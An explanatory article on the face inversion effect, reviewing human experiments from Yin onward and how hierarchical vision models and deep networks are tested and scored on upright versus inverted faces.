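# The face inversion effect in hierarchical models of vision, and how to compare model layers with human data

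## The face inversion effect and hierarchical models of vision

People are worse at recognising a face when it is upside down, which is called the face inversion effect. They can easily see that the picture shows a face, but may not be able to tell whose it is until they turn the picture upright. Psychologists have studied the effect since the 1960s as a clue to how the brain handles faces. Researchers who build computer models of vision later began using it as a test. They give a model upright and inverted faces and measure whether its performance falls the way people's does.

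### A drop, or a larger drop than for objects

Researchers use the term "face inversion effect" in two senses and do not always say which they mean. In the simpler sense, the effect is that people do worse with inverted faces than with upright ones, with no comparison to other objects such as houses or cars. Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026) use the term this way in *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*. So do Tree, Jones and Kramer (2025) in *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks*, and they put the usual drop at about 20%.

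They come into the strict sense, because turning a picture over makes most things harder to recognise. Yin (1969), in *Looking at Upside-Down Faces*, gave people a series of pictures to inspect and then tested their memory, with both series upright, both inverted, or one of each. The pictures showed things that people normally see only one way up. Diamond and Carey (1986), in *Why faces are and are not special*, list the classes that Yin compared with faces in this and a later study: houses, aeroplanes, bridges, stick figures in motion, and costumes from seventeenth- and eighteenth-century paintings. People did better with every class when it was upright, but inversion hurt memory for faces out of proportion. Yin concluded that two factors were at work, a general one that affects anything with a usual way up and another that affects faces alone. The face inversion effect in the strict sense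 is that extra loss, a difference between two differences:

(upright faces − inverted faces) − (upright objects − inverted objects)

In an invented example, inversion lowers people's accuracy from 90% to 70% on faces and from 90% to 85% on houses. The plain effect is the 20-point drop on faces. The strict effect is 15 points, the difference between that drop and the 5-point drop on houses. A model that loses 20 points on both faces and houses shows the same plain effect but no strict effect, because inversion hurts its accuracy equally on both.

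Testing for the inversion effect in the strict sense requires control objects that are comparable to faces. Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of human and marmoset basic-level face categorization based on shape*, asked people to tell a human face from a monkey face, both rendered by computer without colour or texture. As controls, they rendered a camel and an elephant in the same way, with the same range of rotations, sizes, lighting and backgrounds. They chose these animals because, like faces, they have a fixed layout, with a head at the top, a body, and four legs below. Inversion impaired people's performance far more on the faces. The faces and objects must also be tested with the same kind of judgement. Guy and colleagues cite earlier work in which inversion impaired both people and networks more when they had to tell members of one category apart (individual faces, individual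 birds) than when they had to tell one category from another. Comparing "which woman is this?" with "is this a chair or a car?" would therefore produce a large strict effect partly because the questions differ in kind.

Many model studies test inversion only on faces, not on objects. Tan and Poggio (2014), in *Neural tuning size is a key factor underlying holistic face processing*, define the effect strictly but use only face images. Comparing faces with objects changes the images and perhaps also the processing, so they kept the images fixed and varied only the processing. The results they call "object-like" therefore still come from face images. Farzmahdi, Rajaei and colleagues (2015), in *A specialized face-processing network consistent with the representational geometry of monkey face patches*, also tested inversion on faces alone, as did Guy and colleagues (2026). Some studies of deep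 networks are exceptions. Tian, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *The Face Inversion Effect in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, start from the strict definition, and *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* (2024) reports how much inversion reduces performance for both faces and objects.

### From bars to templates: the first four layers of HMAX

A hierarchical feature model is a stack of layers, each of which combines the previous layer's outputs into features that are more complex or more tolerant of change. HMAX is a widely used example, and Serre (2006) describes it in detail in *Learning a Dictionary of Shape-Components in Visual Cortex*. It alternates between S layers and C layers, named after the "simple" and "complex" cells of the visual cortex. S layers match their input against a pattern, which makes their units more selective. C layers take the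 maximum response over neighbouring positions and sizes, which makes their units less sensitive to where a feature is and how big it is. The model of Farzmahdi and colleagues adds two layers, one for view and one for identity, on top of HMAX's first four layers.

One template, a stored pattern of somebody's eye, illustrates this. Tan and Poggio describe such a template as a snapshot. Before testing, the program runs a training photograph through the two lowest layers and keeps a small square of the result. Their smallest templates cover 4 by 4 units of the second layer, roughly the size of an eye or a nose on a face that spans about 17 by 22 units. If the model uses four orientations, as Serre's does, a template of this size holds 64 numbers. The model then processes a photograph of a different person.

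The first layer, S1, covers the photograph with small filters. Each filter responds best to a bar or edge of one orientation and size, and Serre uses four orientations and seventeen sizes at every point. The horizontal filters respond strongly along the middle of the new eyelid, and the slanted ones respond strongly at the corners of the eye.

At C1, each unit takes input from a group of S1 units with the same orientation but slightly different positions and sizes, and passes on the strongest response. If the eyelid shifts a few pixels to the left, a different S1 unit responds most strongly, but the C1 unit's output stays about the same. Serre explains that the model takes a maximum instead of a sum because many weak, irrelevant edges could add up to a high sum, which the next layer could not distinguish from a strong response to a single bar.

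At S2, the model lays the stored eye over each patch of the C1 output in turn and scores the match. Farzmahdi and colleagues give the formula:

R = exp(−γ‖I − P‖²)

Here P is the template and I is the patch being compared with it. The term ‖I − P‖² is the squared distance between them, which is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers. The response R is 1 when the match is perfect and the distance is zero, and it falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The parameter γ (gamma) sets how steeply it falls. With γ at 1, a squared distance of 0.5 gives a response of about 0.61 and a squared distance of 2 gives about 0.14. Doubling γ lowers the first response to 0.37. So the eye template might respond strongly to the new person's eyes, moderately to the mouth, and hardly at all to a bare cheek.

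At C2, the model keeps only the highest of these scores over all positions and sizes. What is left of the eye template is a single number, which records how well the best patch anywhere in the photograph matched that particular eye. Where the patch was has gone. Farzmahdi and colleagues and Tan and Poggio each use 1,000 templates, so a photograph leaves C2 as a list of 1,000 numbers. (Versions of HMAX differ here. In Serre's 2006 account C2 takes its maximum over a neighbourhood only, and more layers follow.)

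A bar rotated by 180 degrees has the same orientation as before, so turning the photograph upside down leaves S1 and C1 with about as much to respond to. But it changes how the features are arranged. In the eye, the upper lid now curves the other way and the brow is underneath. The stored eye template fits this less well, so its best score will probably fall, though perhaps not far, because an eye is fairly symmetrical. The eyes are also now below the mouth, but this doesn't affect the template's score because C2 ignores position. Only a template large enough to cover several parts of the face can register that they have changed places. Consistent with this, Tan and Poggio found that the larger the templates, the more inversion reduced the differences between faces at C2.

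Like HMAX, a deep convolutional network passes an image through layers of small filters applied at every position, so that later layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns. It differs in that its features come from training on labeled images, such as photos labeled with the person's name. Training adjusts the filters until the network gets the labels right.

### Naming a face and matching two

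In both kinds of model, a layer responds to an image with a feature vector, which is the list of the layer's responses to that image. At C2, for instance, the vector has 1,000 numbers. People who work with deep networks usually call it an embedding. Guy and colleagues take theirs from a network's last hidden layer, just before the layer that assigns a name. The experimenter then has to turn feature vectors into answers to a task, and two tasks are common.

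Identification means determining whose face an image shows. Farzmahdi and colleagues used an existing set of images of 20 people, each shown in 37 views from one profile to the other. While building their model, they trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort feature vectors, on 18 views of each person and tested it on the other 19. Random guessing would be correct 5% of the time.

Verification means saying whether two images show the same person. Guy and colleagues measure the distance between the two images' embeddings and count the pair as the same person if it is below a threshold, so they need no list of names. Half their pairs show the same person, so guessing scores 50%. A drop of ten points therefore means something different in the two tasks, even when both use the same layer of the same model. Yin's memory test was a third kind of task, in which people had to recognise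 pictures they had studied earlier.

Explanations of why people do badly with inverted faces nearly always involve holistic processing, which means treating a face as one pattern instead of as separate parts. According to Oxford University Press' textbook *Sensation & Perception, 4e*, people seem to analyse the features of an upright face and the distances between them together, whereas they look at a car or a house more piece by piece. Tree and colleagues cite the Thatcher illusion as early evidence. Turning the eyes and mouth upside down within a portrait of a familiar person makes it look obviously wrong when the portrait is upright, but people often don't notice the change when the whole portrait is inverted.

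The idea of holistic processing is less firm than its popularity suggests. Leong, Ismail and Estudillo (2026), in *Task‐specific associations between holistic processing and individual differences in face memory*, observe that psychologists still define it by the tasks they use to measure it. One of these tasks is inversion. Another is the composite task, in which the top half of one face seems to belong to a new person when it is aligned with the bottom half of another face. The illusion disappears when the halves are misaligned.

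### Whether the drop appears, and why

Most of the modelling work tests whether a model's performance drops when faces are inverted. Such a drop does not show that inversion affects the model for the same reason it affects people.

A drop in the plain sense is easy to produce, because almost any system tuned to upright pictures will do worse when the pictures are upside down, whatever its internal workings. Tan and Poggio's templates were snapshots of upright faces, and the networks of Guy and colleagues were trained only on upright faces. Guy and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks trained on inverted faces did better with inverted faces, so at least in networks, the direction of the effect depends on the orientation of the training images.

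Very different changes to a model can also enlarge the drop. Tan and Poggio enlarged it by widening the templates and changing nothing else, and Guy and colleagues did so by training the same network design on more faces. Each change is sufficient for the effect in a model, but at most one can fully explain the effect in people, and perhaps neither does.

Jeon and colleagues ran their face task on marmosets, small South American monkeys, and found that inversion hurt the animals' performance, though less than it hurt people's. But the difficulty of individual images for marmosets and for people correlated at only 0.23 across 302 images. The correlation rose to 0.38 for upright faces in normal light, still well below the roughly 0.73 that the same laboratory had found for objects. If two primate species can both show an inversion effect and still disagree this much about which images are hard,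 a model that shows the effect may match people even less closely.

The cause of the human inversion effect is also unsettled. Leong and colleagues note that inversion may stop holistic processing, weaken it, or disrupt something else. A model can therefore match only one of these accounts, and it should then reproduce that account's other predictions. Tan and Poggio partly did this. In their simulations, the wide templates that enlarged the inversion effect also produced the composite effect, while the small templates did not. This is better evidence than an inversion effect alone, though it still rests only on faces and on one interpretation of "holistic".

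Guy and colleagues claim only that their experiment proves experience with upright faces is enough to produce the inversion effect in an artificial system. Whether such experience is what produces the effect in people remains open. The networks learn from still images, each labeled with a name, by a method that has no known counterpart in the brain, whereas children see faces move and speak and seldom have anyone to label them.

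## How inversion affects people's recognition of faces

The size of the face inversion effect depends on the task, the comparison objects, and how far the face is rotated from upright. Yin's 1969 paper is still the usual starting point, and its data are detailed enough to test a model against.

### Yin's three experiments

In his first experiment, Yin tested 26 students on faces, houses, aeroplanes and a cartoon stick figure in various poses. In each test, a student looked at 40 pictures for three seconds each, then picked out the one they had seen before from each of 24 pairs. Each test mixed two of the four types of picture, and every student was tested on all four types, both upright and inverted. Yin kept the pictures within each type similar. The faces were studio photographs of men without glasses, beards or unusual marks, and the houses had similar architecture.

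Each class supplied 12 pairs in each orientation. Yin gives the mean number of errors, which the table shows as percentages correct (guessing would score 50%). The last two rows come from his third experiment, which used nine pairs of each kind. The drops are calculated from unrounded percentages.

| Material | Upright | Inverted | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (photographs) | 92.6% | 63.8% | 28.8 |
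| Houses | 81.4% | 71.5% | 9.9 |
| Stick figures in motion | 80.4% | 72.8% | 7.7 |
| Aeroplanes | 69.6% | 67.9% | 1.7 |
| Faces (line drawings) | 85.0% | 70.1% | 14.9 |
| Period costumes | 94.7% | 91.3% | 3.3 |

Inversion changed faces from the easiest material to recognise to the hardest. In the strict sense, the inversion effect in the first experiment is about 19 points with houses as the control and about 27 points with aeroplanes. People found the aeroplanes hard to recognise even when upright, so their accuracy had less room to fall.

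Yin worried that inversion affected faces most only because they were the easiest material to recognize upright. For the third experiment, he therefore chose objects that were at least as easy as upright faces: drawings of figures in period costume, cropped to the head and torso, with the faces left blank. He compared them with an artist's line drawings of faces, cropped so tightly that no hair, ears or chin showed. The costumes were easier to recognize than the faces in both orientations, yet inversion lowered their scores much less. This counts against the idea that inversion always affects the easiest material most. But the costume scores of 95% and 91% are close to the top of the scale, where a real loss of memory can look small in percentage points, so the costumes are not an ideal control.

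In the second experiment, 21 people studied the pictures in one orientation and took the test with them in the other. For faces, they scored about 68% when they studied them upright and saw them inverted at the test, but only about 57% when they studied them inverted and saw them upright. Upright faces at the test were little help to people who had learned them upside down, which suggests that much of the impairment occurs while people first view a face, before they have to remember it.

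Yin also found that people who did well on inverted pictures of the other materials tended to do well on upright ones, but that faces showed the opposite pattern. The 14 people who were better at inverted faces averaged 1.29 errors on upright faces, while the 12 who were worse averaged only 0.42. If this result held up, it would be a demanding test for a model, because a general improvement in the model's features should help in both orientations. But the evidence is weak, because it comes from only 26 people, who made very few errors on upright faces.

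In Yin's test, the old picture in each pair was an exact copy of the one people had studied. A model without noise produces the same feature vector for the same image every time, so it would score 100% in both orientations. To show an inversion effect on this test, the model would need some source of forgetting or error.

### Newer tasks

Memory tests since Yin have often used an old/new format, in which people see one face at a time and say whether they studied it earlier. The Cambridge Face Memory Test is a standardised alternative. People learn six faces and then pick them out of groups of three, first in the same photographs and later in new views and degraded images. People who guess score about 33% on this test, compared with 50% on Yin's.

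Matching tasks ask people whether two faces are the same. Showing both faces at once removes almost all need for memory, but inversion still impairs matching, and Tree and colleagues describe a 20% drop in performance as usual. In delayed matching, one face appears briefly and the other follows after a gap. When the faces differ only in the shape or spacing of their features, people typically get about 74% to 83% right with upright faces and 61% to 71% with inverted ones.

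*Gradual inversion costs as a function of rotation for face recognition* (Williams, Flombaum and Halberda, 2025) measured reaction time instead. People searched a flickering array of five faces for the one that kept changing, and took significantly longer when all five were upside down. The same search with scenes, animals and vehicles showed that inversion slowed people more for the kinds of item on which they were slower in general. Faces fitted the same trend, so by this measure there is no inversion effect in the strict sense.

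That result conflicts with Yin's, in which inversion most impaired recognition of the material people found easiest. Differences between the tasks could explain the conflict. People can notice that a picture in an array is changing without recognising anyone, and reaction times tend to increase proportionally, so inversion can add a longer delay when the task is already slow. Yin's comparison is also limited because most people have years of practice at telling faces apart and almost none at telling aeroplanes apart. A model that reproduces his table therefore matches the effects of people's practice with these classes as much as anything specific to faces.

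### From upright to upside down

Most experiments compare only faces at 0 and 180 degrees. Intermediate angles are a harder test of models, because two models whose performance drops equally at 180 degrees can still differ there.

Accuracy appears to fall linearly as a face is rotated away from upright. Collishaw and Hole (2002), in *Is there a linear or a nonlinear relationship*, asked people to discriminate famous and unfamiliar faces at nine angles, using blurred photographs so that people could not rely on fine details. Accuracy fell steadily the further the face was from upright. In other experiments too, accuracy for sideways faces is usually between that for upright and inverted faces.

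In a search task, Williams and colleagues turned faces in steps of 45 degrees. Reaction time followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, most steeply around 90 degrees, and then levelling off. With only five angles, a shallow S differs little from a straight line, and both put the halfway point at about 90 degrees.

The composite task is the usual way to measure holistic processing at each angle. The measure is how much more the bottom halves of faces interfere with people's judgements of the top halves when the two are aligned than when they are not. Here the published curves disagree:

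- *The Effect of Face Orientation on Holistic Processing* (2008) reports a linear decline over seven orientations, whether the orientations came mixed together or in separate blocks. The effect was no longer significant once the faces were sideways.
- Rossion and Boremanse (2008), in *Nonlinear relationship between holistic processing of individual faces and picture-plane rotation*, concluded from the same illusion that the decline does not follow a straight line.
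- *Holistic face representation is highly orientation-specific* (2018) reports a sharp drop at only 30 degrees from upright.

The 2018 experiment used the complete composite design, which includes both trials where the bottom halves point to the right answer and trials where they point to the wrong one. Differences like this may account for some of the disagreement. But the composite effect weakens early in all of these experiments. If the effect is gone by 90 degrees, it cannot explain why people's recognition keeps getting worse between 90 and 180 degrees. Either the composite task misses some of the remaining holistic processing, or inversion also impairs recognition in another way.

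Independent evidence casts doubt on whether the tasks measure the same thing. *A featural account for own-face processing* cites an experiment in which the inversion effect, the composite effect and the part-whole effect (people identify a nose or mouth better within its face than by itself) correlated poorly. A model could therefore match the human inversion curve but not the composite curve, so each needs its own test.

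Murray, Yong and Rhodes (2000), in *Revisiting the Perception of Upside-Down Faces*, had people rate how bizarre faces looked, from 1 to 7, at orientations from 0 to 180 degrees. The ratings changed linearly with orientation for normal faces and for faces with whitened eyes and blackened teeth. For faces with inverted or moved eyes and mouths, the curve broke between 90 and 120 degrees. Murray and colleagues took the break as a sign that upright and inverted faces go through different kinds of processing, a view that others have disputed ever since.

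### Features or spacing

The traditional explanation of the face inversion effect is that people recognise upright faces largely by the spacing of their features, such as the distance between the eyes. Psychologists call this spacing configural information. On this view, inversion makes the spacing hard to see, but people can still see the features themselves, such as the shape of an eye. Freire, Lee and Symons reported this pattern in a matching task in 2000. People spotted changed features 86% of the time in both orientations, but their accuracy for changed spacing fell from 74% to 57% when the faces were inverted.

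This is hard to reconcile with hierarchical feature models. *Face Processing in Humans is Compatible with a Simple Shape-Based Model* (Riesenhuber, Jarudi and colleagues, 2004) points out that such models have no separate channel for spacing. Replacing a mouth and moving it both change the image, and each alters the model's responses by some amount. If two changes are equally easy to see in an upright face, the models predict that they will be equally easy to see in an inverted one.

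Riesenhuber and colleagues suspected that the earlier results came from how the trials were grouped. Some experimenters had put all the feature changes in one block, and others had shown them to a separate group of people. Someone who sees only feature changes can learn to stare at the eyes and check whether they differ, without using face recognition. This strategy should work nearly as well on upside-down faces, but it fails when the eyes only change position.

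To prevent this, they mixed the two kinds of change at random. They made feature changes by giving a face the eyes and mouth of other people, and spacing changes by moving the eyes or mouth up to two pixels in any one direction. They chose 80 pairs of pictures, out of 2,428, that people in a pilot experiment had judged correctly about 80% of the time when upright. Fifteen new participants then saw each pair both upright and inverted. One face appeared for 300 milliseconds, then visual noise for 700 milliseconds, then the other face for 300 milliseconds, and the participants said whether the two pictures were identical.

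Inversion reduced accuracy by similar amounts for both kinds of judgement, from about 83% to 70% for features and from about 73.5% to 63% for spacing. The difference between these drops was not statistically significant, though with only 15 people the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Under the traditional explanation, the drop for spacing should have been much larger, but it was if anything smaller.

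They then gave 25 other people the same trials in blocks. People who began with the spacing block did about equally well on both kinds of change. People who began with the feature block scored 73% on features and only 63% on spacing, as if they had learned to compare local details and kept doing so when it no longer worked. This is good evidence that blocks change people's strategy, but weaker evidence that blocks caused the earlier findings. Earlier experimenters had found a larger *inversion cost* for spacing, which these percentages don't measure because they combine upright and inverted trials.

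Rossion (2008), in *Picture-plane inversion leads to qualitative changes of face perception*, rejected this explanation. He argued that experiments in which inversion impaired the perception of spacing and features equally had failed to replicate the earlier findings because of problems with their methods, not because they mixed the trials or equalised upright performance. In his view, inversion generally impairs the perception of spacing more than that of features, and this difference between kinds of information makes its effect qualitative.

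Goffaux and Rossion (2007), in *Face inversion disproportionately impairs the perception of vertical but not horizontal relations between features*, tested vertical and horizontal changes separately. Inversion greatly impaired people's ability to see changes in vertical distances, such as the height of the eyes, but only moderately impaired their ability to see changes in horizontal distances or in features. The result was the same whether upright and inverted trials were blocked or mixed. Riesenhuber and colleagues had objected to blocking trials by type of change, not by orientation, so this was not quite the control they had called for. But their own spacing changes combined vertical and horizontal shifts, and averaging over the two could hide a large effect of inversion on the vertical shifts.

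In one of two replies published in 2009, *The shape of facial features and the spacing among them*, Yovel defended the finding of similar inversion effects for both. The size of the effect for features depends on how the experimenter changes them. If the new eyes or lips are also lighter or darker than the old ones, people can detect the change from brightness alone, and inversion reduces their accuracy little. Yovel and Duchaine had shown this in 2006 with one set of spacing changes and two sets of feature changes. Inversion lowered accuracy for spacing from 78% to 63%. For features that differed in both shape and brightness, accuracy stayed at 84%. For features that differed only in shape, it fell from 79% to 62%, slightly more than for spacing. This difference between feature sets explains much of the conflict in the findings without appealing to the order of trials.

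Riesenhuber and Wolff (2009) replied to Rossion in *Task effects, performance levels, features, configurations, and holistic face processing*. They argued that his data and other people's fit their shape-based model, whose units learn from upright faces, and that the two sides were coming to agree about holistic processing. The claim of growing agreement has some merit, because Rossion had never claimed that the brain stores distances between features. He held that inversion disrupts people's ability to see several features at once, and that their perception of spacing suffers because a distance involves at least two features.

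He set this out more fully in *Distinguishing the cause and consequence of face inversion* (2009). On his account, people take in the whole of an upright face at a glance, but inversion shrinks the area they can use, so they have to go over the features one by one. Unlike the simple spacing theory, this account predicts that people looking between the eyes of an inverted face should also have trouble with the *shape* of the mouth, because it lies outside that area. But the account doesn't easily explain why people do better with a whole inverted face than with one seen through a small aperture. When researchers made the upright and inverted tasks equally hard, the aperture did about the same harm in both. If people could use only a small part of an inverted face anyway, one would expect the aperture to do less harm in the inverted task.

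The safest finding from this dispute to test a model against is that inversion impairs people about as much when features differ in shape but not brightness as when they differ in spacing. The model's performance should drop by similar amounts for shape and spacing, with the images matched so that upright performance is equal. Vertical and horizontal shifts should be tested separately.

### The same parts, used less efficiently

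In the debate over features and spacing, experimenters decide in advance what counts as a part of a face. Sekuler, Gaspar and colleagues (2004), in *Inversion Leads to Quantitative, Not Qualitative, Changes in Face Processing*, tried to find out which parts people use without first defining the parts themselves.

On each trial, they showed one of two faces, A or B, under a fresh layer of random visual noise, like the static on an old television. People then said which face it was. Now and then the noise happens to darken the picture just where face A has a heavier eyebrow, and this pushes people towards answering A. No single trial reveals much, but over 10,000 trials the pattern comes out. The researchers averaged the noise separately for each combination of face and answer and calculated

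C = (N_AA + N_BA) − (N_BB + N_AB)

where N_BA, for example, is the average noise on trials that showed face B and drew the answer A. The result C, called a classification image, is a map of the face. It is bright or dark where noise swayed people's answers and grey where noise made no consistent difference.

Seven people each had to tell apart two female faces, two male faces, or both pairs. They needed 53% more contrast to reach 71% correct when the faces were inverted, a clear inversion effect even with only two faces to choose between. Yet the maps showed that people relied on the same parts of the face either way. The area around the eyes and eyebrows made up only 12.6% of the image, but it contained about 75% of the pixels that influenced their answers for upright faces and about 77% for inverted faces.

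People used the region more efficiently when the faces were upright. Sekuler and colleagues compared each map with that of an ideal observer, a calculation that makes optimal use of the difference between the two faces. The correlation with the ideal map was on average 1.72 times higher for upright faces than for inverted ones. They concluded that people extract the same information from an inverted face, but less efficiently.

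A classification image captures only the part of people's behaviour that comes from adding up the influence of separate pixels. It could therefore miss holistic processing, which might well involve combinations of pixels. Sekuler and colleagues checked for this by predicting each person's performance from the classification image alone. People did slightly better than predicted, so something the image doesn't capture was helping them, but it helped by a similar amount for upright and inverted faces.

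Rossion replied that finding the same useful features in both orientations does not rule out a qualitative change. People could rely on the eyes in both cases but see them as part of a whole face in only one orientation. The design also probably led people to concentrate on the eyes, because the two faces in each pair differed most there. People who see the same two faces thousands of times learn where to look. Sekuler and colleagues left open whether their account could explain the composite effect or the Thatcher illusion.

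Even so, modellers can use the experiment to compare more than accuracy. They can run the same noisy faces through a model, calculate its classification image, and see whether inversion changes which region the model relies on or only makes it use the same region less well. A model that relied on the eyes of upright faces and the chins of inverted ones could match people's accuracy exactly and still fail this test.

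### Age and experience

Even young children recognize upside-down faces less well than upright ones. Yin cites a 1963 experiment in which children found it harder to identify upside-down snapshots of their classmates. But Carey and Diamond reported in 1977 that children under eight did not show the extra loss for faces that adults do.

The inversion effect grows as children get older. According to the developmental studies that Guy and colleagues review, people get better at recognizing upright faces while their performance on inverted faces improves little or not at all. Scores on old/new tests and the Cambridge Face Memory Test keep rising past the age of 30. A model of learning should therefore match both the size of the adult effect and the fact that it comes from gains on upright faces. If a model's accuracy on inverted faces fell during training, it could reach the adult gap without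 developing it the way people do.

Changes with age could be due to the brain maturing rather than to experience. Guy and colleagues note that newborns already prefer to look at upright faces, so experience may build on a preference present at birth.

Diamond and Carey found that expert dog judges did worse with inverted dogs, much as they did with inverted faces. Campbell and Tanaka (2018) tested people who could recognise individual budgerigars. Inversion impaired these experts as much with budgerigars as with faces, while novices had trouble only with inverted faces. The experts had presumably learned to recognise the birds long after infancy, so the extra loss that Yin attributed to faces alone can arise for another class of object if people learn to tell its members apart.

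One man, born with his head upside down, has seen other people's faces from an inverted perspective all his life. Guy and colleagues cite a study by Duchaine and colleagues in which he was better at detecting and identifying inverted faces than upright ones. He is only one person, and his condition may have affected more than his view of faces. But even if he had only lacked the usual advantage for upright faces, that would be hard to explain by maturation alone and would support a role for experience.

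## How a model layer is scored on upright and inverted faces

There are several ways to turn a layer's feature vectors into a score. One score may show that the layer does worse on inverted faces, while another computed from the same vectors shows no drop.

In *A specialized face-processing model inspired by the organization of monkey face patches* (2016), the published version of their study of the six-layer model, Farzmahdi, Rajaei and colleagues measured the inversion effect in four ways: the distance between feature vectors, a similarity matrix, a two-dimensional map of the images, and the view-invariant identity selectivity index (VISI). These measures can't be compared directly with Yin's data because none is a percentage of faces identified correctly, although scores based on correct answers have pitfalls too.

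### Identification accuracy

To identify faces, Farzmahdi and colleagues used a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary with the widest margin between one person's vectors and another's. The score is the share of test images it identifies correctly.

The meaning of a drop in accuracy depends on the classifier's training images. Suppose inversion moves all the face vectors to a new part of the feature space but leaves them as far apart as before. A classifier trained only on upright faces will then fail on inverted ones because its boundaries are in the wrong place. A classifier trained on inverted faces can learn new boundaries, and its accuracy will fall only if the layer has lost information about identity.

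A score on inverted faces can depend heavily on whether the classifier was trained on upright or inverted ones. In *The impact of stimulus size and orientation on individual face coding*, Taubert, Van Belle and colleagues (2018) recorded 57 face-selective neurons in two monkeys looking at pictures of 12 people. The neurons' responses can be treated as a layer's output, with 57 numbers per picture. A classifier trained and tested on upright faces named 38.6% correctly, and one trained and tested on inverted faces named 36.5%. But a classifier trained on upright faces and tested on inverted ones named 10.1% correctly, no better than chance (about 8%).

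A researcher could therefore report almost no inversion effect or a complete collapse from the same set of recordings. Taubert and colleagues concluded that the neurons still carried identity information, but in a different pattern. Changing picture size reduced accuracy much less. A classifier trained on large faces correctly identified 29.6% of the small ones.

The right training for a comparison with people depends on what the people did. Someone who sees an upside-down photograph of a colleague has learned the face upright, like a classifier trained on upright images. In Yin's main experiment, people studied inverted faces and were tested on inverted faces, which is closer to training on inverted images. In his second experiment, people studied the faces upright and did no worse on inverted faces than people in the main experiment. The two groups were different, but this suggests that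 people carry over from one orientation to the other something that the classifier on the monkeys' neurons did not. An experimenter can also train on a mixture of both orientations, which usually makes the drop smaller and gives the classifier practice with inverted faces that most people have never had.

A layer's score also depends on the list of possible answers. Tian and colleagues took a face-trained network, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained that layer to sort images into 30 people and 30 individual cups. The retrained network classified 83% of the inverted faces as cups, a mistake people would hardly ever make. If the only possible answers had been the 30 people, the network would sometimes have picked the right one, and its accuracy would probably have fallen less with inversion.

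The number of choices changes a layer's score even when the layer stays the same. *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (Das and Geisler, 2020) works through a case in which an observer must find the one signal among several alternatives. With the same two distributions, the best possible accuracy is 74% with two alternatives, 64% with three and 58% with four. A model's score on naming 20 people therefore can't be compared directly with a human score on a two-choice test.

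### Verification and AUC

Verification needs no classifier, only a measure of how similar two feature vectors are. In deep networks the usual one is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' corresponding entries, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 whenever the vectors point in the same direction. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1 although they lie 5 units apart. If inversion weakened every response by the same factor, the cosine similarities would not change.

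The AUC avoids the threshold that counting errors would require. It is the chance that a random same-person pair has a higher similarity than a random different-person pair, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose three same-person pairs have similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and three different-person pairs have 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. The same-person pair is higher in eight of the nine comparisons, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. AUC stands for "area under the curve", meaning the ROC curve, which plots correct "same" answers against false ones as the threshold moves.

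A drop in AUC means that the two sets of similarities overlap more. In the networks of Guy and colleagues, inversion lowered the AUC by 0.018 after training on hundreds of images, by 0.089 after thousands and by 0.18 after tens of thousands. The AUC can be compared directly with human performance because it is the accuracy expected from an observer who sees one same-person pair and one different-person pair and has to say which is which.

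Most human matching tasks show one pair at a time, though, and the AUC can miss errors in these tasks. If inversion raised every similarity by 0.2, the order of the pairs and the AUC would stay the same, but an observer who kept the threshold that worked for upright faces would judge many pairs of different people to be the same person. Large shifts do occur. In one layer of the face-trained network, Tian and colleagues found that the average correlation between different people was 0.27 for upright faces and 0.84 for inverted ones. (They averaged each person's images first, so these figures don't show how much same-person pairs shifted.) Guy and colleagues also computed accuracy at the best threshold, but choosing a new best threshold for inverted faces would hide the same error. Setting the threshold on upright pairs and keeping it for inverted ones exposes the error.

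Guy and colleagues wanted to compare inversion effects between conditions with different upright scores, so they also divided the drop by the upright score:

(upright − inverted) / upright

Dividing the drop in AUC by the upright AUC can mislead, because chance performance is 0.5, not 0. A network that falls from 0.60 on upright faces to 0.50 on inverted faces has lost all its ability to match them, while one that falls from 0.95 to 0.79 has lost a little over a third of its advantage over guessing. Both get a normalised effect of 0.17. Dividing the drop by the upright AUC minus 0.5 would give 1.0 for the first network and 0.36 for the second.

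Error bars can reflect variation between image pairs or between trained networks, so it helps to check which. Yovel, Grosbard and Abudraham, in *Deep learning models challenge the prevailing assumption that face-like effects for objects*, drew 1,500 same-class and 1,500 different-class pairs, split them into 30 batches and calculated an AUC for each batch. Their statistical tests treat the batches as separate observations, although all the batches for a category come from one trained network. These tests suggest that the result would hold for new image pairs, but they don't show whether it would hold for a newly trained network. Guy and colleagues trained over a thousand networks and counted each as one observation.

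### The distance between people

Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, extended to as many dimensions as the layer has units:

d(a, b) = √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²

Farzmahdi and colleagues averaged this measure over different people seen from the same angle. They took a smaller average for inverted faces to mean that the model told the people apart less well.

The model's templates come from upright faces, so an inverted face may fit them less well and produce weaker responses overall. The distances between responses would then shrink too. Whether these smaller distances lead to more errors depends on how much the responses vary by chance.

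For example, let the vectors of two people lie 1.0 apart when the faces are upright and 0.2 apart when they are inverted. Add random noise with a standard deviation of σ. The best boundary lies halfway between the two vectors, so each person has a margin of D/2, where D is the distance. The observer makes a mistake only when noise pushes a response across the boundary. The chance of a correct answer is

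accuracy = Φ(D / 2σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. (The ratio D/σ is d-prime.) The result depends on what happens to the noise when the responses shrink:

| Noise under inversion | σ upright | σ inverted | Accuracy upright | Accuracy inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 0.25 | 0.25 | 97.7% | 65.5% |
| Variance shrinks in proportion to the responses | 0.25 | 0.11 | 97.7% | 81.4% |
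| Standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the responses | 0.25 | 0.05 | 97.7% | 97.7% |

The distance falls by 80% in every row, while accuracy falls by 32 points, 16 points or not at all. The middle row uses a common approximation for real neurons. A paper that reports only the distances has therefore not predicted any loss of accuracy.

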